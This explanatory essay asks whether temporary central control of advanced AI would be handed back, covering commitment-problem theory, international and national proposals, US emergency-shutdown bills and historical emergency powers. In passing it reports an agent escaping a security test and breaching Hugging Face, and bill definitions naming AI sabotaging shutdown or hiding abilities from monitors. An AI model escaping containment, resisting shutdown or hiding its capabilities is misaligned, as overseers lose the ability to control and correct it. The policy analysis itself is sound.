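# Temporary centralization of control over AI: would it end as promised?

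## What temporary centralization of AI means and why its end is hard to promise

Temporary centralization of AI is the idea that one body, or a very few, should control the most advanced AI while it is most dangerous, and give that control back once the danger has passed. The body could be a government agency, a consortium of states or a company under public supervision. Supporters usually point to competition. Several companies and at least two great powers are building increasingly capable systems, and each has reason to fear that a month spent on safety testing would give its rivals a month's lead. A single controller would have no rivals to outrun, so it could slow down or stop when stopping matters most. But it would also have the most powerful technology in the world and no competitor to keep it in check, and it might then refuse to give up control.

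No such controller exists at the end of 2026. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability. But some people do want one. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer had already made the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control, always with the same argument. People on either side of that dispute can still ask how a public monopoly on AI would end.

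### The terms

The phrase "acute risk period" goes back at least to MIRI (2017), a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. It means the time during which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe because adequate safeguards do not yet exist. (The wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* on the forum LessWrong uses the phrase more broadly, for any time at which humanity is able to destroy civilization, including by nuclear war.) MIRI describes a "stable period" that would follow, in which people can take their time deciding what they want from the far future, since irreversible choices made under time pressure would probably go catastrophically wrong. The follow-up note *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* clarified for some readers that MIRI meant this as a description of how things might go well, not as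 its own plan. The two stages give a reason to make emergency control provisional, because whoever ends the danger should not settle everything else in the same rush.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can do, though writers draw the line in different places. Superintelligence is much more capable than that, and MIRI (2024) defines it as AI that can substantially surpass humans in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

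Centralization means placing the development of advanced AI, or the power to stop it, in one body or a very few. A regulator able to halt every large training run would count, even if it never trained a model. The holder is the body that has this power temporarily. Devolution is the return of control to many governments, firms or citizens, and the successor is the person or body that receives it. Unlike a province or a factory, an AI model's weights can be copied perfectly, so a holder can hand them over and still have them. Real devolution therefore requires another condition, such as enough computing power in other hands to match the holder's, or some assurance that the holder has stopped running its own copy.

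### Why one controller might be safer, and why it might stay

Both halves of the argument appear in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Competing projects each have an incentive to build new capabilities first, and that incentive could be strong enough to make them neglect safety. This neglect would do the most harm between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable. Merging the projects would end the race between them.

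The safety gain from centralization may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could ease a race among several projects. Rivals also sometimes improve safety by scrutinising each other's systems or by publishing safety research to look responsible. China might speed up in response to a merger of American projects. Forethought's tentative best guess is that centralization would do net harm because it concentrates power. But *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, grants that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of AGI could go badly, identifies control versus distribution as one of the main trade-offs in which a remedy for one risk can worsen another.

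Forethought's note suggests that a single project could operate under checks and balances, such as limits on its right to make money or lobby politicians, and a duty to be open about its capabilities and risks. Competing firms restrain one another because each has to survive in a market, but the restraints on a single project would be matters of policy, and so "easier to go back on". A date for handing back control would also be a matter of policy, so it would be easier to go back on too.

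Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how concentrated power could become. The first project to build AGI decides what the AGI is to obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then accelerates AI research so much that superintelligence follows quickly (an intelligence explosion), the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it can get its way against all rivals and keep that position. It could still give power back by publishing the weights or passing them to political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice". The note acknowledges that all of this is speculative. Competitors may catch up soon, or bottlenecks may slow progress, and a private company would find it harder than a state to gain such an advantage, since its own government could watch it and take it over. But outsiders cannot know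 in advance which of these outcomes will occur, so a promise that holds only if AI progress is slow gives them little assurance.

### A sincere promise that nobody should believe

In this example, a holder promises to give up control after one year. The figures below are invented and show value to the holder in arbitrary units.

| | On the day of the promise | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping control | 100 | 300 |
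| Loss from breaking its word | 50 | 20 |
| Net value of keeping control | 50 | 280 |
| Value of handing control back | 60 | 60 |
| What the holder prefers | hand back | keep |

A holder of centralized control over AI can sincerely promise to hand it back and later have reason to keep it. Suppose that when the holder makes the promise, control is worth 100 to it and outsiders can impose a loss of 50 if it stays. Keeping control would bring 50 and handing it back would bring 60, so the holder intends to hand it back. After a year of centralization, better AI has tripled the value of control to 300, and outsiders have fallen behind and can impose a loss of only 20. Keeping control now brings 280 and handing it back still brings 60, so the holder stays. To make it leave, outsiders would need to be able to impose a loss of more than 240, up from 40 a year earlier.

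This hurts the holder as well. Suppose an unrestrained race is worth 30 to each side, and temporary control that ends as promised is worth 60 to the holder and 70 to everyone else. Permanent control is worth only 10 to everyone else. Both sides prefer temporary control to the race, but outsiders who foresee that the holder will keep control expect to end up with 10, so they refuse and everybody races. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to convince others because whoever made it will later gain by breaking it. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect will be kept. The result depends on the second column. If AI progress were slow, or outsiders kept their leverage, the figures after a year might look much like those at the start, and the promise would hold.

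In the classic treatment, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever it would have decided. His answer was partly that states hide their strength and resolve from each other, and partly that they cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. For example, a rising state that wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak may promise a declining neighbour permanently generous terms. Once it has grown strong, it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to accept. The declining state foresees this and may attack now to avoid a worse peace later.

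Fearon illustrates this with July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, and in principle both sides could have preferred such a deal to war. But a stronger Russia would have been able to push Austria-Hungary further, and would have been tempted to do so whatever its original aims, so the promise was too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. Fearon claims only that this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. In his model, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, and the distrust comes from their situation.

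Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. Let Δ be the rise in one state's chance of winning and d the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), a shift of 20 percentage points makes Δ(1 − d) equal to 0.16, which is below 0.2, so peace can hold. A shift of 30 points makes it 0.24, and peace breaks down.

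The same mechanism, Powell noted, drives models of coups and of long civil wars. What these have in common is a stream of benefits that the parties cannot commit to share, a wasteful way for each to seize a portion by force, and a balance of power that moves. Write M₁ and M₂ for what each party could secure by force today, M₁′ for what the first could secure in the next period, B for the value of the whole stream and δ for the weight the parties put on the future. Bargaining breaks down if

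δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how fast power is moving towards the first party. The right side is the total the two could save by not fighting. If the shift is large and rapid enough, the party that used to be weak "is certain to want to renege". An AI holder closely resembles the first party. At the start it needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and political consent, which other people can withhold. With superintelligence, it might need few of these. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any of them reaches superintelligence.

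The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro raise a good objection to Fearon's account, summarised in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. They point out that a shift in power often comes from an investment that takes time to pay off. If others can fully observe the investment, they can deter it in advance, and the shift never happens. War then requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. This is a reason to let outsiders see inside any central AI project, but it doesn't solve the problem, because temporary centralization asks outsiders to permit the shift for the sake of safety. They would have to let the shift go part of the way, know when to stop it, and then stop it.

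A slower shift does not necessarily help them either. Powell describes a later result by Fearon about bargaining over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each concession moves the balance only slightly, the two states never fight. One keeps raising its demands, and the other keeps giving way because fighting would leave it no better off at any step. Gradual centralization could likewise meet no resistance at any stage and still end with a holder of control that nobody can remove.

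People keep many promises to protect their reputations, but that motive works badly here. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot make them trustworthy, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to punish it. Roger Myerson, an economist at the University of Chicago, found a similar weakness in the promises of rulers. A leader who is still competing for power needs supporters, and they must expect a reward. Once he has beaten his rivals, he may be able to do without broad support and be tempted to ignore what he owes. A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case of having beaten one's rivals.

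The remaining option is to buy the holder out. In the example, the holder loses 220 by leaving after a year, the gap between 280 and 60. If outsiders value their freedom at more than that, some price would suit both sides. This is an instance of what economists call the political Coase theorem, which holds that without obstacles to bargaining, people should agree on efficient policies however power is divided among them. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?*, explained that the theorem fails because those in power cannot bind their own future actions, as no outside agency has the power to enforce the bargain. This makes a buyout very hard to arrange, whoever acts first. If outsiders pay first, the holder can take the money and stay. If the holder leaves first, it gives up the power with which it could have made them pay.

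Some laboratory evidence supports the mechanism. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants bargained under different rules about what they could commit to. Groups did better when they had more ways to commit, even when using them required the players to redistribute political power among themselves. The stakes were tiny compared with control of superintelligence, so the experiment can't show how strong a guarantee an AI holder would need. But it does suggest that the ability to make binding promises is worth building before anyone needs it.

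### Four questions for every case

Whether a holder gives up control depends on a few factors that the example took as given but that vary widely between real arrangements.

1. Who decides that the emergency is over? The example had a fixed date. If the holder makes the judgement instead, it can stay without ever breaking its word, simply by finding that the danger persists.
2. Who can force the handover? This is the loss of 50 that shrank to 20. What counts is the power outsiders will have on the last day of the arrangement, after centralization has done its work.
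3. What does the holder lose by leaving? The answer covers the value of control itself, but also whatever awaits the people in charge afterwards, from an honourable retirement to prosecution.
4. Is a successor able to take over? A willing holder may find that no one else has the staff, the computing power or the safeguards to run what it is giving up, and an unwilling holder can use the same lack as a reason to stay.

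## Proposals to control AI centrally for a limited time

People who want to centralize AI usually explain at length how the arrangement would begin but say little about how it would end. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI progress, Marsh complains that strategists jump between a Manhattan Project, a "CERN for AI" and other models with little discussion of how anyone would get out of those institutions. The complaint is mostly fair. One of the main proposals has an end date and another has rough conditions for ending, but the plans for a national project have neither.

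### An international project with a deadline

The philosopher William MacAskill made the one proposal that includes a date, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A coalition of democracies would build AGI together, then superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. He expects to be wrong about many of the specifics, but includes them because a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

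Members would give the project a near-monopoly. They would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps counted to measure the computing used in training) without the project's approval. They would also accept inspections to check that an approved model was not learning to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants the monopoly mainly because it would make a pause possible, and even a few months' pause during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

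Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and all countries in good standing 10 per cent, with the remaining 23 per cent for sale to later investors. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The founders' combined 67 per cent would be just enough to meet the voting threshold.

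The draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out the second requirement, so two-thirds of the votes is enough. Companies may buy shares but may not vote them. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make even the major decisions alone.

MacAskill borrows the idea of an interim treaty from Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. "Definitive arrangements" would have to replace the treaty within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. This plan handles the end of the emergency better than most, because whoever held control would not judge whether the danger had passed. If necessary, an expert committee would decide the narrower question of whether AGI had arrived, though the draft leaves open who appoints the committee.

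The draft's weakness is that it has no rule for what happens if the members have not agreed on a replacement by the interim treaty's last day. The treaty might lapse, leaving nobody with clear authority over the most powerful AI in the world, or it might continue. The United States would benefit if it continued, and because amendments need two-thirds of the votes, its 52 per cent would let it block any amendment that took power away from it.

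The timing makes this worse, because the five-year period starts when AGI arrives, which is also when the project's power may begin to grow fastest. MacAskill himself takes seriously a scenario in which AI algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In that scenario, governments negotiating at the end of the five years might have little bargaining power left.

One reason to wait, according to Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government*, is that people would design a government for a world with AGI much better with more time to think and AGI to help them. But the note concedes that handing power back would be the first project's own choice, and an end date in a treaty would not remove that choice. As a physical safeguard, MacAskill proposes that the founding countries share off-switches for the data centres and each hold part of the encrypted model weights. He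 intends these measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing everything. They would protect the founders from one another, but a country outside the group would have no off-switch.

### A halt with no date

Researchers at MIRI propose centralizing the power to stop AI development and leaving the building of superintelligence for later. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together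 cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

The treaty would also restrict research. Better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run 243 times smaller would produce an equally dangerous model, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers. Banning the research is meant to keep the controls from spreading in this way, but it would mean that governments decide what scientists may study.

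Under the agreement, control would be held by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The agreement has unlimited duration, but Scher and colleagues expect it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that showing this might require several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence. Misuse would also have to be under control, and a globally monitored project would have to exist to continue development with due caution. If governments adopted that last condition, another central arrangement would replace the agreement when it ended.

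These conditions are suggestions, and the article on duration contains none of them. Any proactive decision by the Council requires consensus, so either government could keep the restrictions in force after the other had decided they were unnecessary. The draft also lets the head of the coalition's technical body tighten the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. Unlike the main restrictions, such a change lapses if the two governments disagree, because it needs the Council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

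Other countries would have little say in ending the agreement. The Council would invite them to a review conference every three years, but would not have to adopt their amendments. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently inoperable. It would still face sabotage or military strikes if others found credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The two leading powers have a more practical way out, since the agreement could hardly survive if either left. Scher and colleagues point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which also had unlimited duration but ended when the United States withdrew in 2019.

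A council that only forbids building stronger AI has less to gain from keeping control than a project that builds it. The value of control would probably grow slowly, because the council would not be getting stronger AI every month while everyone else waited. The two governments would still have great power over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse this power, but argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence built by a private company. That is a serious argument for accepting the Council, but it isn't evidence that the Council would dissolve itself.

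### National projects and a lead to spend

A purely American government project would be easier to set up than either of these. MacAskill considers it one of the main alternatives to his own plan and acknowledges that it has some advantages, including less bureaucracy and fewer people a spy could steal secrets from. But it would have no foreign partners able to restrain it.

Marsh sorts the possible strategies into four plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. In Plan B, which the AI Futures Project also calls "burn the lead", the US government has no strong agreement with China. It works with cooperative AI companies and sabotages uncooperative projects, such as Chinese ones, until it is at least a year ahead. It then builds the most capable AI it can still control and uses its lead to have that AI do alignment research. Plan C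 is similar, but companies are in charge and the government has little involvement. Plan D is an open race in which the leading company does not care about alignment.

Plan B comes closest to temporary centralization, and it contains a clock of a kind, because a year's lead runs out after a year. But that limits only the time for safety work. If the research succeeds, the government will have both a controllable superintelligence and a rival that has nearly caught up, which is a poor moment to ask it to give anything away. Marsh calls it unclear how the United States would get out of such a race and lists several possibilities:

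- It could impose its will on China and the rest of the world by means of a decisive strategic advantage.
- It could hand control early to superhuman AI systems that might not be aligned.
- China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps as far as a world war.
- The two countries could make a deal after all, though years of hostile chip production would have made it harder to verify.

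Only the deal would put the holder under rules that also applied to others. Marsh adds that leaders in Plan B could more easily claim that strategy required exclusive access to the models and that transparency would slow the country down. The outline is brief, and none of its four plans covers handing power back. Marsh suggests a two-year term for a joint congressional committee on AGI, but the committee would investigate AI companies, not control any AI. The post is not the AI Futures Project's official position, although most of the project's employees tentatively agree with the post.

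### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in a note for Forethought that the West should probably have several AGI projects rather than one. Competing companies employ people with the skill to spot wrongdoing in a rival's AI and a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, few such people would be left outside the project, so insiders could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty to one person without anyone noticing. The project would also have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to make do with much weaker ones. And because the White House can closely follow only so many projects, a single one would probably grow closer to the government than any of several would. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would concretely stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was hugely powerful, and they have seen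 no plan that convinces them.

They also expect the safety benefits to be small, since regulation could ease the domestic race without a merger, and China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal model weights. They don't accept that centralization is inevitable, either. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

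Those who see racing as the greater danger object that dividing power among several companies does not help if one of them builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. Marsh thinks it extremely likely that, without government oversight, at least one company would rush to build such a system. Scher and colleagues doubt that even regulation could prevent this, because regulators do not know how to align a superintelligence either.

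Much of the disagreement is about the risk from misaligned AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe below 10 per cent and accept that a high enough risk of AI takeover would outweigh their worries about concentrated power. Scher and colleagues regard even 10 per cent as intolerable and believe developers are not on course to solve alignment in time.

But the two sides are comparing different proposals. Hadshar and Davidson argue against a Western merger that keeps competing with China, which closely matches Plan B. Their prediction that China would speed up does not apply to MIRI's treaty, which would stop both countries. MacAskill's project falls in between. He tentatively favours it because several governments would watch one another, but he lists concentration of power among his main hesitations. The argument about racing may justify the risk that whoever holds control keeps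 it permanently, but it does not reduce that risk.

### Emergency powers in American bills

In 2026 members of Congress proposed a much narrower central power, under which an official could order a company to restrict its AI or switch it off. None of their bills had become law by early December. The first followed an accident in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models got out of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the accident in July.

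Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies with very large AI systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from its monitors, escaping its developer's control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage by conduct nobody intended. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

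The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts, and the power itself has no sunset clause, which would end it on a set date unless legislators renewed it. Congress receives a report but has no vote. A company has 48 hours from the start of an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the start of the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The company can use these reviews to argue that the Secretary was wrong to issue the order, but if the danger passes in the fourth month, the bill gives it no new opportunity to make that case.

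The Secretary would also update the law's definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could widen them. As written, the bill covers companies that sell access to their AI and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems a company does not offer to others, although the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would also exclude a secret government project, for a similar reason. In late November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

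The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would put a time limit on each order. According to a summary of the July version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would rest on a preliminary judgement and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it. If one followed the other, a company could wait 135 days for the first renewal decision. Still, unlike an order under the kill switch bill, a FRONTIER order would end if the official in charge did nothing.

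Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, without new bill text. The revision would leave stricter state laws in force. The July bill would have barred states from adding certain obligations for AI developers, and a June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have displaced state AI rules for three years, temporarily centralizing AI lawmaking in the federal government.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that two more proposals had appeared by early December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI and can block dangerous models. Under MONITOR, companies would need approval before releasing any advanced model.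 This licensing rule would not depend on an emergency, so it would not end when the danger passed. The Trump administration already runs a similar arrangement in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published the framework it was using, so outsiders cannot check whether the arrangement has an end.

California's government issued its own recommendations on 18 November, including baseline safety standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objected that the Californian and federal proposals would allow emergency shutdowns without specifying what evidence should trigger them. The objection also applies to ending a shutdown, because if a law does not define an imminent catastrophe, it is hard to show the official who declared one that it is over.

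The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Supporters of a permanent ban do not promise to hand power back, so their case does not depend on whether people believe such a promise. But they do have to defend a restriction that would remain even if researchers learned to build superintelligence safely.

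The case for giving officials faster powers rests partly on the problems caused by acting without them. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that gets out of control. In June, after a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of Anthropic's new models, the Commerce Department resorted to export controls on two of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time and had to cut off everyone. A power designed for restricting AI models could have been more precise.

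The department lifted those controls before the end of the month. This is only one episode, but it fits what one would expect from the four questions. The department had never run the models, so it lost little by lifting the controls, and Anthropic was ready to switch the models back on. The kill switch bill would also make it possible to restore a model, since a company under a shutdown order must keep its model weights. An official who lifts such an order risks blame if the AI then does harm, but a government that gives up its own superintelligence loses far more and has to find someone fit to receive it.

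The table sets out how five of these arrangements could end.

| Arrangement | Who decides that it is over? | Who can force the end? | What does the holder lose? | Who takes over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's international project | A deadline counted from AGI, with no rule if talks fail | Founding members, with shared off-switches | For the US, majority control of superintelligence | Whatever body the members agree on |
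| MIRI's halt | The US and China, by consensus | In practice either of them, by leaving | The power to block advanced AI worldwide | Perhaps a globally monitored project |
| Plan B, "burn the lead" | The US government | Rivals, at the risk of war | Its lead, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage | Nobody named |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An appeals court, if the company asks within 60 days | Little | The company |
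| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary of Commerce, at each renewal | The 45- or 90-day limit, if nobody renews | Little | The company |

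## Emergency powers in constitutions, from the Roman dictatorship to today

Governments have long given one person exceptional power that was meant to be temporary. About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions contain rules for a state of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. These rules usually let the executive take over some of the work of parliament and the courts, and suspend some civil rights. Their designers faced the same commitment problem that temporary control over AI would raise, which is how to ensure that the power is given back. The Roman dictatorship solved this problem for about three centuries.

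### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally had two chief magistrates, the consuls, who served for one year. In a crisis the Senate could ask them to appoint a dictator, who outranked every other magistrate. One of the consuls, sometimes chosen by lot, nominated the dictator and could not nominate himself. Consuls therefore had a good reason not to agree to a dictatorship lightly, because it gave them a superior.

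The dictator received a specific task, such as leading an army against a particular enemy, and Romans expected him to resign once he had done it. In any case, he could serve no more than six months, without renewal. The consuls and other magistrates stayed in office under him. The Senate kept control of public money, and the tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, seem to have kept their veto. At least some former dictators faced prosecution for what they had done.

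The consuls stayed in office during a Roman dictatorship, so someone was always available to take over. The dictator lost little by resigning, since he remained a senior member of a small aristocracy and could hope for further office. He would also have found it hard to stay on, because his soldiers were citizens on a short campaign, with farms to go back to and no special reason to follow him against the Senate.

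The Romans appointed about ninety dictators in this period, and the ancient record shows hardly any of them overstaying. The official lists do show four years in the late fourth century BC with a dictator and no consuls, but most historians think later compilers invented those years to make the chronology fit. A bigger problem is that many of the ninety never held dangerous power. Some only ran elections while the consuls were away, organised games, or hammered a ritual nail into the wall of the Temple of Jupiter. Their resigning on time is weak evidence that a dictator with an army would do the same.

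Cincinnatus is the famous example, but the evidence for him is poor. In the historian Livy's version, a neighbouring people called the Aequi trapped a Roman army in 458 BC, and the Senate's messengers found Cincinnatus at work on his small farm. He rescued the army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote more than four hundred years later, and Romans did not begin writing histories until about 200 BC, so nobody can verify these details. Even in Livy's version, Cincinnatus delayed his resignation for the trial of a man whose false testimony had driven Cincinnatus's son into exile.

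Marcus Fabius Buteo is a less famous dictator, but the evidence for him is better because he lived close to the time when Romans started writing history. He was made dictator to fill the Senate's empty seats after Hannibal killed a large part of its members at Cannae in 216 BC. Livy says he named 177 new senators and resigned immediately. He had no army, but he could have filled Rome's most powerful body with his friends and stayed in office.

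After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. Then Sulla captured Rome in a civil war. Both consuls were dead, so an interim official put a law to the assembly that made Sulla dictator, with no fixed term, to write laws and reorganise the state. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He eventually resigned, after rebuilding the constitution to suit himself, but no rule required him to. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year, then for a term of ten years, and early in 44 BC he took the office for life, a few weeks before senators murdered him.

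The old safeguards had depended on weak armies as much as on law. By Sulla's time, soldiers served for years in distant provinces and relied on their general for land when they retired. A general with such soldiers could ignore a time limit. Someone who controlled superintelligence might be able to do the same, since they would need little cooperation from other people.

### Four modern clauses

The table gives the formal rules in four countries. South Africa's rules are current, and the others are those in force when the events below took place.

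| Clause | Who declares the emergency? | Time limit | Who can end it against the government's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Germany, Article 48 | The president | None | A majority of the Reichstag (parliament) |
| France, Article 16 | The president | None | Nobody, short of removing the president |
| India, Article 352 | The president, on the government's advice | None, once parliament has approved it | Nobody, short of bringing down the government |
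| South Africa, section 37 | Parliament | 21 days, then up to three months for each renewal | The courts, or the National Assembly by refusing to renew |

On paper, the Weimar clause had a better check than the French one. But the German president could also dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930, after the Reichstag cancelled Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget decrees, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decrees again. At the election in September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated government by decree, partly because they feared what another election would bring. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg signed sixty or more emergency decrees. The day after the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, he signed one for Hitler's government that suspended basic rights "until further notice", and it stayed in force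 until 1945.

The clause had been useful before that. Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, used it more than a hundred times against uprisings and hyperinflation, and the republic survived both. That outcome depended on having a president who wanted parliament to resume governing.

In France, Charles de Gaulle invoked Article 16 on 23 April 1961, after four retired generals had seized Algiers. The putsch collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers until 29 September. France's highest administrative court later ruled that it could not review either his decision to invoke the article or how long he applied it. An amendment of 2008 introduced limited review. After 30 days, sixty members of either chamber can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for the emergency still exist, and after 60 days the Council must examine the question anyway. The reform makes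 it harder for a president to pretend that a crisis continues, but the Council's opinion, which is public, does not bind him, so he still decides when the powers end.

A later French emergency formally ended, but some of its powers remained. France declared it under an ordinary statute after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. *Permanent Emergency* recounts that parliament wrote several of the powers into permanent law just before they expired in 2017, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship by force of law.

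India's emergency began in June 1975, less than two weeks after a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. She had the president proclaim an emergency because of "internal disturbance" and told her cabinet the next morning. The authorities detained more than 100,000 people without trial, including most opposition leaders. Parliament then barred the courts from reviewing the proclamation and postponed the election due in 1976. The emergency ended after Gandhi herself called an election for March 1977, which she lost.

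The next government's 44th Amendment made such an emergency much harder to start and easier to stop. It replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground and required the cabinet to give its advice in writing. Each house now has to approve an emergency within a month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members, and approve it again every six months. A tenth of the lower house can force a special sitting, at which a simple majority can end the emergency. Ending an emergency therefore takes fewer votes than extending it, which is perhaps the best idea in any of the four clauses.

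It has not protected Indian democracy from every kind of emergency power. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country study, Narendra Modi's government has used such powers in opposition-governed states, and in 2018–19 it combined emergency measures with a constitutional change to revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

South Africans wrote section 37 of their constitution after years of emergency rule under apartheid. The National Assembly may extend an emergency once by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 per cent, or 240 of its 400 votes. The African National Congress won 266 seats in 1999 and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. With the 159 seats it won in 2024, it would need 81 votes from other parties for each later extension.

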